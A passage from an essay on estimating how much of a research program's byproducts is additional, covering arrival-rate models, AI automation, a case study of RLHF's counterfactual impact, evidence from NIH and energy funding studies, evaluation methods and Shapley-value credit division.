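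| 0.05 | 20 years | 88% (4.4) | 79% (7.9) | 63% (12.6) |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 63% (3.2) | 43% (4.3) | 25% (4.9) |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 37% (1.8) | 20% (2.0) | 10% (2.0) |

Over ten years, a tenfold difference in the rate changes the share only fourfold, so a rough rate can still give a useful answer.

A shorter period raises the share but lowers the amount. At a rate of 0.2, cutting the period from twenty years to five raises the share from 25% to 63%, while the amount falls from 4.9 units to 3.2. A fundraiser can therefore get a high percentage by assuming that the byproduct will soon be obsolete. Lengthening the period adds little to the amount once H is much longer than the average wait, because the amount levels off at v/r. At this rate, a theorem that stays useful for a century adds no more than 5 units.

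These shares are lower than the simple D/T rule would suggest. At a rate of 0.2 the average delay is five years, so the rule would make 50% of a ten-year value additional, but the formula gives 43%. The formula gives less because the average includes some delays of fifteen or twenty years, and the years after the tenth add nothing.

### Several drivers at once

When independent drivers might each produce the byproduct, their rates add. Suppose a university group has a rate of 0.1 per year, a company 0.15 and a group of volunteers 0.05. The chance that none of them has finished after t years is the product of their separate chances, e^(−0.1t) × e^(−0.15t) × e^(−0.05t) = e^(−0.3t), so together they behave like a single driver with a rate of 0.3. The company alone would take 6.7 years on average. With all three working, the first to finish would take 3.3 years on average. Over ten years, the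 program's additional share is 52% if the company is the only rival and 32% if all three are working.

Adding the rates is wrong when the drivers depend on the same thing. Suppose two teams would each have a rate of 0.2 if a new training method works and zero if it doesn't, and the method has an even chance of working. An assessor who halves each rate and adds them gets a combined rate of 0.2 and a share of 43%. But if the method works, the combined rate is 0.4 and the share is 25%. If it doesn't, neither team ever delivers and the share is 100%. The correct share is the average of these two, about 62%.

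### Choosing a rate and giving a range

Average rates of independent discovery are a reasonable starting point. Over ten years, Clancy's rate of 2% to 3% a year for ordinary papers implies that 86% to 91% of the value is additional, and his 10% rate for important ideas implies 62%. The protein races had rates of 6% to 17% a year, which imply that 46% to 75% is additional. An assessor should then adjust these estimates using evidence about the particular byproduct.

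For a named rival, the best guide is how often similar plans succeeded. If four of the ten tools on an old roadmap existed five years later, the rate for a planned tool is −ln(0.6)/5, or about 0.1 per year. The rate should be higher for a rival with staff, a grant and a working prototype, and lower for one with only a paragraph in a grant application.

A constant rate poorly describes a rival who has almost finished. Suppose a company plans to release its tool in a year, and there is a 90% chance that it will. The program then adds one full year plus a tenth of the other nine, or 1.9 units out of ten. In this case, the original year-by-year sum is better than a single rate.

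If the search found nobody, an assessor can work out how likely that result would be at different rates. Suppose every input had been available for ten years and nobody outside the program used them. At a rate of 0.3 a year, that would be only 5% likely, so it is good evidence against any higher rate. At 0.07 it would be as likely as not. The result is little help in distinguishing 0.07 from 0.01, but even at the unfavourable rate of 0.3, 32% of the value over the next ten years would be additional, and at 0.07, 72% would be. One such year is much weaker evidence than ten, because at a rate of 0.3 it would happen 74% of the time. These estimates assume that the future will resemble the past years, which it may not if a company has just begun to need the tool.

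To give a range, an assessor can pick the lowest and highest rates that an informed person might defend, and report the share and the amount for each. For a single number, the assessor should average the shares, not the rates, and weight each share by how likely its rate is. With even odds on 0.05 and 0.5, the average of the shares is 49%, but the share at the average rate is only 34%. The two differ because much of the expected value comes from the chance that the rivals are slow, and averaging the rates understates the effect of that chance.

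### If AI systems begin to do the work

The constant rate is hardest to believe where AI systems may soon do the same kind of work. Suppose the rate is 0.2 for two years and then jumps to 2, because rivals can hand most of the job to AI. The first two years add 1.65 units. There is a 67% chance that nobody else has produced the byproduct by then, but after the jump a rival takes only six months on average, so the remaining eight years add 0.34. The total is 1.98 units, or about 20%, compared with 43% without the jump.

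The share depends heavily on when the jump comes. If it comes after five years, the share is 33%. Lermen (2026) collects relevant predictions from AI companies and warns readers to consider who is making them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected an AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built the intern. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put a 60% chance on AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. If there is a 60% chance that the jump comes after two years and a 40% chance that it never comes, the share is 29%. But Clark was talking about research on AI itself, and his estimate does not apply directly to other fields. Software for writing proofs might see a similar jump, while brain mapping would still need tissue and microscopes.

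The jump probably won't be as sudden as in this example. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* argues that building AI into real projects takes time even after full automation is possible. It quotes an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which he calls quite optimistic, of one year with AIs that speed up work threefold and another with AIs that speed it up tenfold, with half the benefit lost to delays and the special difficulties of safety work. That loss reduces the speed-ups to twofold and 5.5-fold. If rivals meet the same friction, and their rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4 in the third year and stays at 1.1 from the fourth, the share is 26%.

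AI could also make the byproduct useless instead of easier to copy. If the byproduct stops mattering after two years, H is 2 and the program adds 1.65 units, or 82% of the total. That share is four times as high as when AI helps the rivals, although the program adds slightly less. An assessor who expects AI to change a field should say which effect they mean and compare amounts as well as percentages.

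### Discoveries that come in sequence

The formula treats a byproduct as useful in itself, but some results matter mostly because others build on them. One participant in the 2024 discussion of discoveries that nobody else was near offered a simple model. Suppose there is one important discovery a year, each has to wait for the one before, and each is worth $1 billion a year once it exists. If somebody makes the 2025 discovery in 2024, every later discovery also comes a year early. The world then always has one more discovery than it would have had, so over ten years the early result is worth $10 billion. If only that one discovery came a year early, the gain would be $1 billion.

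This makes a short delay look very costly, but only if the whole lead lasts. If the lead halves at each step, the ten-year gain is about $2 billion.

Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made a related estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He guessed that if AI development were slowed by a year now, roughly half to two-thirds of that delay would later disappear because people would pick up the easy gains faster. If the same holds in reverse, a year's head start would shrink to between four and six months.

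So an assessor has to find out what was holding up the next result. The byproduct's early arrival brought later work forward if researchers could not begin without it, but not if they were waiting for faster computers. Some results lead to little further work. Another participant in the 2024 discussion suggested that John Conway's surreal numbers, a number system that grew out of his study of games, were a "leaf node" of this kind and felt more like an invention than a discovery. Such a result could be very unlikely to come from anyone else and still have little effect on later science.

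### A test: learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. To apply it to a language model, engineers have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and adjust the language model to produce answers the second model scores highly. Christiano and his colleagues worked on RLHF at OpenAI because they saw it as a first step towards aligning far more capable systems. It also helped turn language models into products, so there were commercial reasons to develop it as well as safety ones.

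In early 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano argued about RLHF's effects with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Researchers usually have an incentive to overstate the influence of their work. But critics thought RLHF had done harm by making AI more profitable and so speeding it up, which gave Christiano, who had done the work, an incentive to argue, as he did, that it hadn't made much difference.

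Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. He recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. His first project at OpenAI, in 2017, went surprisingly well, but a prototype with language models that year didn't look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined in mid-2017 and in 2018 started a larger team, which completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano's team then refined the method until it seemed ready for products. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

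He thought RLHF was always going to happen and that his team did it before it mattered much commercially. In his view, imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well at the time. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he called RLHF "mostly a case of acceleration" and contrasted it with his later research, which was "crazy enough that it might not happen" without him and his colleagues.

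Habryka disagreed that RLHF was overdetermined, meaning that it had enough separate causes to happen anyway. He thought it was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the earlier OpenAI model. He said that in the year and a half between the two releases, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF work except Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which helps his case. He also remembered people defending RLHF work in earlier conversations by saying that it probably wouldn't happen otherwise. Christiano replied that he had never thought that.

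Christiano did name a driver, John Schulman. He believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, also credits Schulman with leading the creation of ChatGPT and with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. OpenAI used PPO in the RLHF training of a model it released days before ChatGPT, so Schulman clearly had the skills. Habryka answered Christiano that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stayed away if someone had convinced him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano. DeepMind would be a doubtful example, since Irving had moved there.

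Whether Schulman counts as a driver depends on the baseline. If the baseline excludes only Christiano and Irving, it still includes Schulman, who would probably have arrived at RLHF. If it excludes everyone who joined OpenAI partly out of concern for safety, it might exclude him too.

The two also disagreed about the substitute for RLHF. Habryka thought that supervised training on example conversations would have been much harder to control, especially for a company trying to stop a chatbot from saying offensive things. He cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which he called economically unviable. Another participant had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, but someone else thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself more than older models that also lacked RLHF. Sydney is suggestive evidence at best, because the claim that it was trained without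 RLHF was a guess.

The arrival model helps show which of these disagreements matter most. In this example, the byproduct is a working method for tuning language models on human preferences, available in 2019 and useful for ten years. The assumed rate is 0.05 for the first year, when few people were interested, and higher after GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020. The rates below are invented, but the last column provides a test of them. It gives the chance of seeing no unconnected team in the two and a half years before ChatGPT, which is what Habryka claimed to see.

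| Rate after GPT-3 | Additional share over ten years | Chance of no unconnected team before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 29% |
| 0.15 | 57% | 69% |

If Habryka was right about the other laboratories, the quiet years favour the lower rates. Christiano's best answer is that demand was weak in those years, so they show little about what companies would have done once they were selling chatbots. If the rate stayed at 0.05 until late 2022 and then jumped to 2, the share is 36%. This scenario requires demand to have risen even without ChatGPT in the form it took. Christiano thought demand would have risen anyway, because the public was badly underestimating language models and would probably have realised this when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT.

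The estimate depends more on how well imitation learning could have replaced RLHF than on any of these rates. If imitation learning would have given users four-fifths of the benefit from the start, RLHF adds only the last fifth, and the 19% to 57% in the table becomes 4% to 11%. If it could not have produced a chatbot that a company dared to release, the table's figures stand. An assessor with a week for this case should therefore spend most of it comparing models trained with each method, looking at how often each model's output would embarrass its owner as well as at average quality.

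Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering. By the critic's logic, he said, building bigger language models made no difference either, since somebody would have done that too. He added that any harm had to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that the effect isn't zero just because somebody else would have done the work. In the model, it would be zero only if the rivals arrived at once. But his reply leaves open how much sooner RLHF arrived because of his work, and whether anyone used the extra time.

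Christiano and Habryka made some progress on the first of these. Habryka had estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought it made more sense to ask how many dollars it had moved forward, and by how long. After learning that Habryka was comparing his figure with a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, Christiano accepted that an increase of 2% to 5% was plausible. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very advanced AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks on his figures. Christiano would credit it with a much smaller share. After a long argument over whether the work mattered at all, they differed by a factor of perhaps ten or twenty, and both estimates were well under a year.

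The second question, whether anyone used the extra time, troubled Christiano more. He had wanted RLHF early so that people could move on to harder methods, such as training AIs to debate each other in front of a human judge. But he conceded that most of the follow-up work did poorly on GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. The methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected to show interesting results. People could have waited for others to develop RLHF, he said, and worked in the meantime on approaches that did better at small scale. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact. In the sequence model, the next results depended on bigger models, so getting RLHF early probably moved them up very little.

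### Discounting work that AI will do later

Alignment researchers often plan to hand much of their work to AI systems, which affects how much their present work adds. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* responds to a common argument about s-risks, which are risks of enormous suffering. People say that research on s-risks adds less than alignment research because, if alignment goes well, aligned AIs can do the s-risk research later. The essay replies that the same argument applies to alignment research, since handing the work to AIs is the main plan of OpenAI's alignment team and part of Anthropic's. Someone in the discussion said that they already discount alignment work for this reason. Someone also thought that alignment work was still more likely to make a difference to its own problem than s-risk research was, though by less than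 people claim.

To be consistent, a program that plans to have AI write most of its proofs has to assume its rivals will have AI too when it estimates how soon they would have produced the same byproduct. If the program expects a tenfold speedup from AI in two years, the university group with the prototype will probably get the same speedup, unless the program has models that nobody else can use.

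The discount should depend on when the byproduct becomes useful. In the example where the rate jumps from 0.2 to 2 after two years, a tool that people use from the first day loses a little over half of its additional value, which falls from 4.32 units to 1.98. A theorem with no use in the first two years loses about seven-eighths of the value it would add over the other eight, which falls from 2.67 units to 0.34.

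Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that this way of counting leaves out how unfinished human research can guide future AI researchers. It gives them directions that people already partly understand, so the people who began the research can point the AIs towards developing it. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgment about what to study. He thinks this matters most for agent foundations and decision theory, which may have no practical use for decades if only humans work on them. On this view, an early theorem is valuable because it steers the AI work, and it does most of its good just when, according to the formula, somebody else could soon have proved it.

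Charbel-Raphaël, a reader who disagreed, accepted that half a paper is better than nothing but thought that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful, which is close to the eightfold drop in the example. He also objected that such research takes effort away from other work, such as monitoring current systems, and could steer AIs towards a mistaken theory. He suspected that people committed to such research would welcome any argument for continuing it. Another reader, Davidmanheim, sided with Nesov because people tend to treat their most likely forecast as if it were certain. If human-level AI comes soon but far more capable systems take much longer, slow research has more time to become useful.

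It is also uncertain whether anyone will follow the steer. Readers of *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* disagreed about who will decide what the AIs work on. One thought AI companies would, so a theory their leaders don't respect won't be pursued. Another replied that as long as one leading company sells access to its models, outside researchers can pursue their own ideas. A third expected companies to keep most of their computing power for themselves once AI can speed up their own research. So for a program whose byproducts are theorems, it matters whether anyone with access to strong models has said they intend to use them.

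*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses a stronger form of the discount, the claim that most of the safety work that matters will happen at "crunch time" and that most present work is marginal. The paper suggests that people who say this may be short of ideas, but acknowledges some logic in their reasoning. Whether the logic holds depends on how human and AI work combine. Suppose humans produce 10 units of understanding before the AIs take over. If the AIs then add 1,000 units, losing half of the human work reduces the total by about half a percent. If the AIs instead multiply whatever they inherit by a hundred, losing half of the human work halves the result. A library of routine proofs is probably closer to the additive case, because an AI capable of such proofs can produce them from scratch. A definition that lets people state a new kind of problem might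 be closer to the multiplicative one.

The discount is also smaller for anything that takes time to collect. A reader of Nesov's essay gave the example of research on ageing, much of which consists of measuring very slow changes in the body. AI may analyse these measurements far better than people can, but it can't go back and take them. Lifetime recordings of an animal's brain would be similar, whereas AI could probably write software for tracing neurons through images later.

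## Comparing funded work with work that was not funded

The arrival rates used so far came from judgments about rivals and from averages across science. Economists who study research funding often use a more direct method and follow applicants who were turned down. Choosing which applicants to follow is difficult because funders try to pick the strongest, so the winners would probably have done better than the losers even if nobody had received a grant.

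*The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* reports that the top papers from laboratories with more money are cited more often. But the link also holds for money that arrived after the paper came out, which can't have improved it. Good laboratories evidently attract money, so a simple comparison would credit the money with work they would have done well anyway.

### Separating luck from merit

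One solution is to compare applicants just above and just below a funding line. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a committee of scientists scores each application, and each of the agency's institutes then funds applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. The worst score that still gets funded is called the payline. Applications just on either side of it are almost equally good, so if the funded group later does better, the money is the likely reason. An assessor can learn from this how funding affects applicants near the line, but little about how it affects outstanding ones, who may have had other offers.

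The cut-off method also depends on agencies following the reviewers' ranking when they decide what to fund, but many let their staff depart from it. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of an NIH fellowship for young researchers, concludes that the method does not fit many ways of funding science.

A lottery avoids this problem. The funder discards the weak proposals and draws winners at random from the rest, as New Zealand's Health Research Council has done for some grants since 2013. Winners and losers then differ only by luck, and the comparison covers every proposal in the draw. The comparison still needs many proposals. Suppose 20 of 40 teams win, and six winners and three losers produce a useful tool. The grants appear to have doubled the number of tools, but if they made no difference, chance alone would give the winners six or more of the nine tools about 23%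 of the time.

Both methods compare teams with other teams. Economists study the effect of money on a whole area of research by looking for windfalls, which are cases where the funding rules happen to give one area more than anyone intended. Suppose six applications from the same area fall very close to the payline. On average three would succeed. If five succeed, the area has by chance received two more grants than expected, and an economist can compare it with areas that were less lucky. The comparison includes people in the area who never applied.

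### What grants did for recipients and for fields

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, examined all applications for NIH's standard research grants from 1980 to 2000, successful or not. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. A similar researcher without the grant would therefore have published about 14 papers. Jacob and Lefgren attribute the small effect to a competitive market for research funding, in which people who lose one grant tend to find another.

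In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) studied how NIH funding affected drug and biotechnology companies. They divided the agency's grants into research areas, each defined by a disease, a scientific approach and a year. For each institute, they took the 25 applications on either side of the payline and counted any funding an area won beyond the half it was expected to win as a windfall. They also checked that these windfalls were due to luck. Within the window, better-ranked grants did not lead to noticeably more papers or patents, and a windfall in one year did not predict the area's funding in the year before or after, as it would have if the area had been fashionable.

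An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents in that area, whether or not the patents cited NIH-funded work. If public money had only replaced private research, the figure would have been close to zero. The estimate is rough, with a 95% range from about zero to 5.3. A second estimate, based on all the differences in funding between areas, was 3.2 and much more precise, but it would be more biased if NIH was funding areas that companies were already moving into. Half of the patents that built on NIH research were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant for, so a count limited to the intended disease would have missed them.

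Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, found a similar pattern in energy research by studying US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Some states automatically add money to any federal award a local firm wins, regardless of the project's quality, so two technologies can receive the same federal money but different totals. For every patent by a firm with a grant, Myers and Lanahan estimate three more by others who benefited. About 60% of this spillover stayed in the United States, and much of it was in technologies quite different from those the department had targeted.

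The size of the spillover depends on how closely a patent must match the purpose of the grant. The National Academies' *Appendix C* gives results from an earlier version of the study, which matched the wording of the department's funding calls with that of patents. Other US inventors produced about 2.5 patents for each one by a grant recipient if loosely related patents counted, but 0.5 if only close matches did. Counting all US inventors, an extra patent cost about $0.3 million on the loose definition and $2.3 million on the strict one. For a moonshot, the loose definition is like claiming "better verification tools", and the strict one is like claiming Plumbline.

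According to the same appendix, inventors in the recipients' own states generally did more work on the targeted technologies. But inventors in states with no recipient produced about 0.6 fewer closely matched patents for each one by a recipient. They seem to have cut back because others had public money. The same effect makes rivals' work after a moonshot is announced a poor guide to what they would have done without it.

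### Why the results fit together

A grant can have little effect on what its recipient publishes and still bring companies several extra patents, because it can free another funder's money for a different team. Suppose NIH can fund one of two equally good teams and a charity can fund one more. NIH chooses the first team, the charity funds the second, and each publishes 14 papers. Comparing the two teams would suggest that the NIH grant had no effect. But without NIH, the charity would have funded the first team, and the second would have published perhaps four papers with very little money. The NIH grant therefore added ten papers, all by the team NIH turned down.

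Something like this probably explains part of the gap. Ten million dollars pays for about six average NIH grants, which on Jacob and Lefgren's estimate means about six extra papers by the recipients. Those papers would have to be unusually useful to lead to nearly three company patents. More likely, a good part of the gain came through teams that other funders could now afford, or through people who trained on the grants and later moved to industry. The two studies covered different years and measured different things, though, and the patent estimate is imprecise enough that the real gap could be smaller.

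The right comparison for a moonshot depends on whether another funder exists. Jacob and Lefgren studied established biomedical researchers in the richest country for biomedical research, who could apply elsewhere, so one would expect a grant to have a small effect on them. A founder whom ordinary funders have already turned down lacks those options, so a moonshot's money could make a much larger difference.

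### What the researchers would have done instead

Extra funding produces more research only if there are people to do it. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee argued that government research money may largely raise scientists' pay, because the number of trained people can't grow quickly. In the extreme case, public projects hire engineers away from private ones and the total amount of research doesn't change.

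Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used defence spending to estimate how government-funded research affects the research companies pay for themselves. Their data covered 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years, and French firms from 1980 to 2015. National defence budgets rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks, and these changes affect aerospace much more than textiles. They used these changes to predict how much defence research money each industry would receive for reasons unrelated to its own prospects. A 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in company-funded research. On these estimates, about $3.0 billion of defence research in US aerospace in 2002 led to about $1.9 billion of extra private research.

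That is good evidence against full crowding out across an industry, but it applies less well to a moonshot. Spending can rise faster than research does if some of the money goes into higher pay. An aerospace industry can also train or recruit engineers over several years, whereas an alignment program may need twenty people within months who understand both probability theory and proof assistants. The pool of such people is small, so most of those it hires will be leaving related work.

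Moretti and colleagues also explain why public money can attract private work, and a moonshot could do the same. It might pay for a microscope facility or a library of proofs that makes other people's projects affordable, or show a company that a method works. An assessor should look for these gains as well as the losses.

The losses are easiest to estimate one hire at a time. Take the earlier tool that is worth one unit a year for ten years, with an arrival rate of 0.2, so that the program adds 4.3 units. Suppose the program hired six people:

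- Two left jobs that equally good successors filled within months.
- Two left a proof library worth 0.3 units a year, which came out five years late as a result.
- Two would otherwise have joined a rival team that was building the same tool.

Subtracting 1.5 units for the delay to the library leaves a net gain of 2.8. Whether to adjust for the rival team's loss of two people depends on how the assessor set the arrival rate. If the assessor imagined that team at full strength, the rate already includes those two people's work and there is nothing more to subtract. If the assessor based it on how the team struggled after losing them, the rate is too low, because the program helped cause the struggle.

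Sometimes a program displaces work that its funder would be glad to lose. If a researcher would otherwise have gone to an AI company to make its models more capable, a funder who thinks AI is moving too fast will count both the work gained and the work lost as benefits. A funder who cares mainly about medical spillovers from brain mapping may count the same hire as a loss. The most reliable evidence of what people would otherwise have done is what they were doing in the month before joining and what other offers they had. It's best to ask when they are hired, because five years later people tend to remember the job they took as the only one they considered.

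### What citations can show

In 2025, Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat studied how a 40% smaller NIH budget would have affected new drugs, work that Clancy summarises in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* They used peer-review scores to identify the bottom 40% of NIH awards from 1980 to 2007, which a smaller budget would have cut. They then looked for links between these "at risk" grants and the drugs that US regulators approved from 2000 to 2023.

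Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* reports that 14 of 557 drugs (2.5%) had a patent that directly acknowledged an at-risk grant. By another measure, 65 drugs (12%) had strong links to at-risk research, and 286 (51%) had patents that cited at least one paper from an at-risk grant. Depending on the measure, the same history can support a claim that the NIH cut would have affected 2.5% of the drugs or 51% of them.

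The highest figure does not mean that half of the drugs would be missing, because drug patents cite many papers. In the 2019 study, Azoulay and colleagues put the average at 14 and noted that it may not be reasonable to treat all of them as necessary. Suppose that a patent cites 14 papers and each has an independent 5% chance of coming from an at-risk grant. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. The counting rule also matters a lot. In the same study, $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.5 patents that cited the research if each patent is divided among the papers it cites, and 18.4 if every cited paper gets credit for a whole patent.

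The lowest figure could also be too high, because a team that acknowledged an at-risk grant might have found money elsewhere, as Jacob and Lefgren's results suggest many do. But those results describe what happens when one researcher loses a grant. If NIH, the largest funder of biomedical research in the world, had cut two-fifths of its grants at once, charities could not have funded everyone who lost one. The 51% figure could be too low, because knowledge also travels through trained people, conversations and chains of papers that a patent never cites. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life changing medicines* reports that the researchers described "extensive connections" between medical advances and the at-risk grants, and that wording is about right.

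Defenders of a speculative program often have a list of products and papers that cite it. An assessor can use the list to find people to question. They can check whether each later work uses the program's code or data, builds on its idea, or only mentions it in the introduction, and then ask the later team what it would have used instead. If a team spent a month looking for an alternative and found none, that is stronger evidence that the program was needed than many passing mentions.

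### Why a moonshot is harder

Sampat's *Taking Stock* calls biomedical research perhaps the best case for studying science funding, because decades of records connect grants to papers, patents and drugs. Even in that field, Azoulay and colleagues had more than 14,000 combinations of disease, method and year, and their windfall estimate only just excluded zero at a loose standard of evidence. An alignment moonshot is a single program that may produce three tools and a handful of theorems, some of which will not matter for twenty years, and we cannot observe what would have happened if it had narrowly missed its funding.

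Often there is no payline because a director chose the projects by judgment. Averages from larger programs are also of limited help. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, warns that results from a specific government program may not represent public research funding in general. A moonshot is further from the average than most programs. Its value, if any, may come from one unlikely success, and an average over ordinary grants would be almost no help in estimating that value.

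### What an evaluator can do

Before funding a program, an evaluator can write down a dated forecast of what they expect to happen without it. A useful forecast would be specific enough to be wrong, such as "There is a 45% chance that somebody outside the program will release an open tool for proving bounds on control software by the end of 2029. The most likely source is the university group that already has a prototype." Applicants have a reason to predict that nobody else will do the work, and their rivals have a reason to predict that many others will, so someone without a stake should make the forecast and store it where nobody can revise it.

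An evaluator can test a forecaster on proposals the funder rejected, even though nobody can check a forecast of a world without the program once the program exists. Suppose the funder rejects ten proposals, and the forecaster gives each one's main byproduct a 30% chance of appearing within five years anyway. If three appear, the forecaster seems well calibrated. If six appear, the forecaster was too pessimistic about other people's work, and the forecasts for the funded proposals probably share the mistake. For a byproduct that stays useful for ten years, raising that chance from 30% to 60% cuts the additional share from 72% to 46%. The rejected proposals won't be a perfect guide, especially if the funder rejected some of them because others were likely to do the work.

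An evaluator should contact the rejected applicants a few years later and ask whether they did the project, when, in what form and with whose money. If a team built its tool anyway, that is the closest thing to direct evidence of what would have happened without the program's funding.

Rejected applicants also show how much researchers' output grows without the funding. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared young Russian medical researchers who won grants with those who were rejected, and found that the winners' articles and citations grew no more. The study combined these results with similar ones from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark and found a small apparent benefit, which it attributed to the winners already being productive at the start of their careers. A director who compares only fellows' output before and after a fellowship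 will see growth whether or not the fellowship helped.

Before the first payment, the funder and the program can agree on a stopping rule that states what result would end the work, when it is due, and who decides. The rule should cover the byproducts too. Otherwise a program that has missed its main goal can continue indefinitely by pointing to the tools it makes along the way, without anyone asking whether those tools justify the cost. One sensible rule is to stop paying for a byproduct once a company or public agency would pay for it. Someone whose salary doesn't depend on the decision should make it. Funders do sometimes stop, as ARIA did with a line of work in Safeguarded AI, and stopping also frees people with scarce skills to do other things.

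When a program closes, runs out of money, or changes direction, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did in 2024, what other people do next can help show whether its byproduct would have happened anyway. This evidence needs careful reading, because continuing an existing byproduct takes less work than starting one.

| What happens after the money stops | What it suggests | Another explanation |
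|---|---|---|
| Users pay someone to maintain the tool | Outside demand is real, so others had a reason to build it | They would pay for upkeep but never for the invention |
| Staff carry on at a university | The people mattered more than the grant | The program trained them or gave them the idea |
| A rival releases its own version | The program had been discouraging rivals | The rival is reusing the program's code |
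| Nobody does anything | There were few independent drivers | The work was finished, or nobody needed it |

An evaluator can separate these explanations by deciding in advance what to check and when. For a proof tool, that might be the number of outside contributors six months after the program ends, and whether anyone has updated the tool for the current version of the proof assistant after two years. The evaluator can also check where the staff went. If most of them return to the projects they left, the program had been crowding those projects out.

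A larger test may already be under way. ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) reports that by May 2025 the US government had terminated more than 2,100 NIH grants, worth about $9.5 billion. Tracing which of those projects found other money, and how long it took, could show what other funders are willing to pay for. It would understate how easily a single project could replace its funding, because so many teams were looking for money at the same time. The government also didn't choose the grants at random, so projects on some topics may have had more trouble finding new money than others.

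## Dividing the credit among several contributors

Most byproducts have several contributors. For example, a program's staff may write a proof tool with a foundation's money, using a proof assistant that other people built. Each party's counterfactual contribution need not add up with the others to the tool's total value, as the two proofs of Parisi's conjecture showed.

Suppose a tool worth 100 units of value costs $1 million, and two funders have each set aside the full amount. If either dropped out, the other would pay, so each funder's contribution is 0. Now suppose the tool costs $2 million, each funder has offered half, and nobody would replace either of them. The tool would not be built without both, so each funder's contribution is 100, and the total is 200, twice what the tool is worth.

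*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that such figures are correct but should not be added together. In its example, Victoria gives $1 million to effective animal charities because one organization persuaded her to pledge the money and another told her where to send it. If any one of the three had been absent, the money would have gone somewhere worse, so each has contributed $1 million. Their joint contribution is also $1 million, because it is measured by removing all three at once. The individual contributions are measured by removing one at a time, so there is no reason to expect them to add up to the joint contribution.

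### How the Shapley value divides a total

Suppose a moonshot and the mainstream field both work on a proof tool. The moonshot alone would have produced nothing of value, the mainstream alone would have produced a tool worth 60, and together they produce one worth 100. The moonshot's counterfactual contribution is 100 − 60 = 40 and the mainstream's is 100 − 0 = 100, which makes a total of 140 for a tool worth 100.

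The Shapley values are the averages of what each adds in the two possible orders.

| Order of joining | Moonshot adds | Mainstream adds |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, then mainstream | 0 | 100 |
| Mainstream, then moonshot | 40 | 60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 80 |

The shares add up to 100. In effect, the mainstream keeps the 60 it could have produced alone, and it splits the 40 that needed both contributors with the speculative program.

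For n contributors, contributor i's share is the sum, over every group S that leaves i out, of

s!(n − s − 1)!/n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where s is the number of members in S and v(S) is the value that S would have produced without anyone else. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, explains that a few simple conditions force this formula. The shares must add up to the total, equal contributors must get equal shares, and anyone who never adds anything must get nothing. If two separate projects go into one calculation, each contributor's share must also equal the sum of its shares in the two.

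If any one of three contributors could have produced a byproduct worth 90 alone, the first to arrive adds 90 and the others add nothing. Each comes first in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 30, but a counterfactual contribution of 0. If the byproduct had needed all three, the last to arrive would add 90, so each would still have a Shapley value of 30, but a counterfactual contribution of 90. A funder therefore can't tell from the Shapley value alone whether it could drop one of the three without losing the byproduct.

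The calculation also requires a value for every possible group, which means 8 groups for three contributors and 1,024 for ten. Most of these groups never worked without the other contributors, so their values have to be estimated. An assessor who has trouble estimating one baseline should keep the list of contributors short.

### One tool claimed three times

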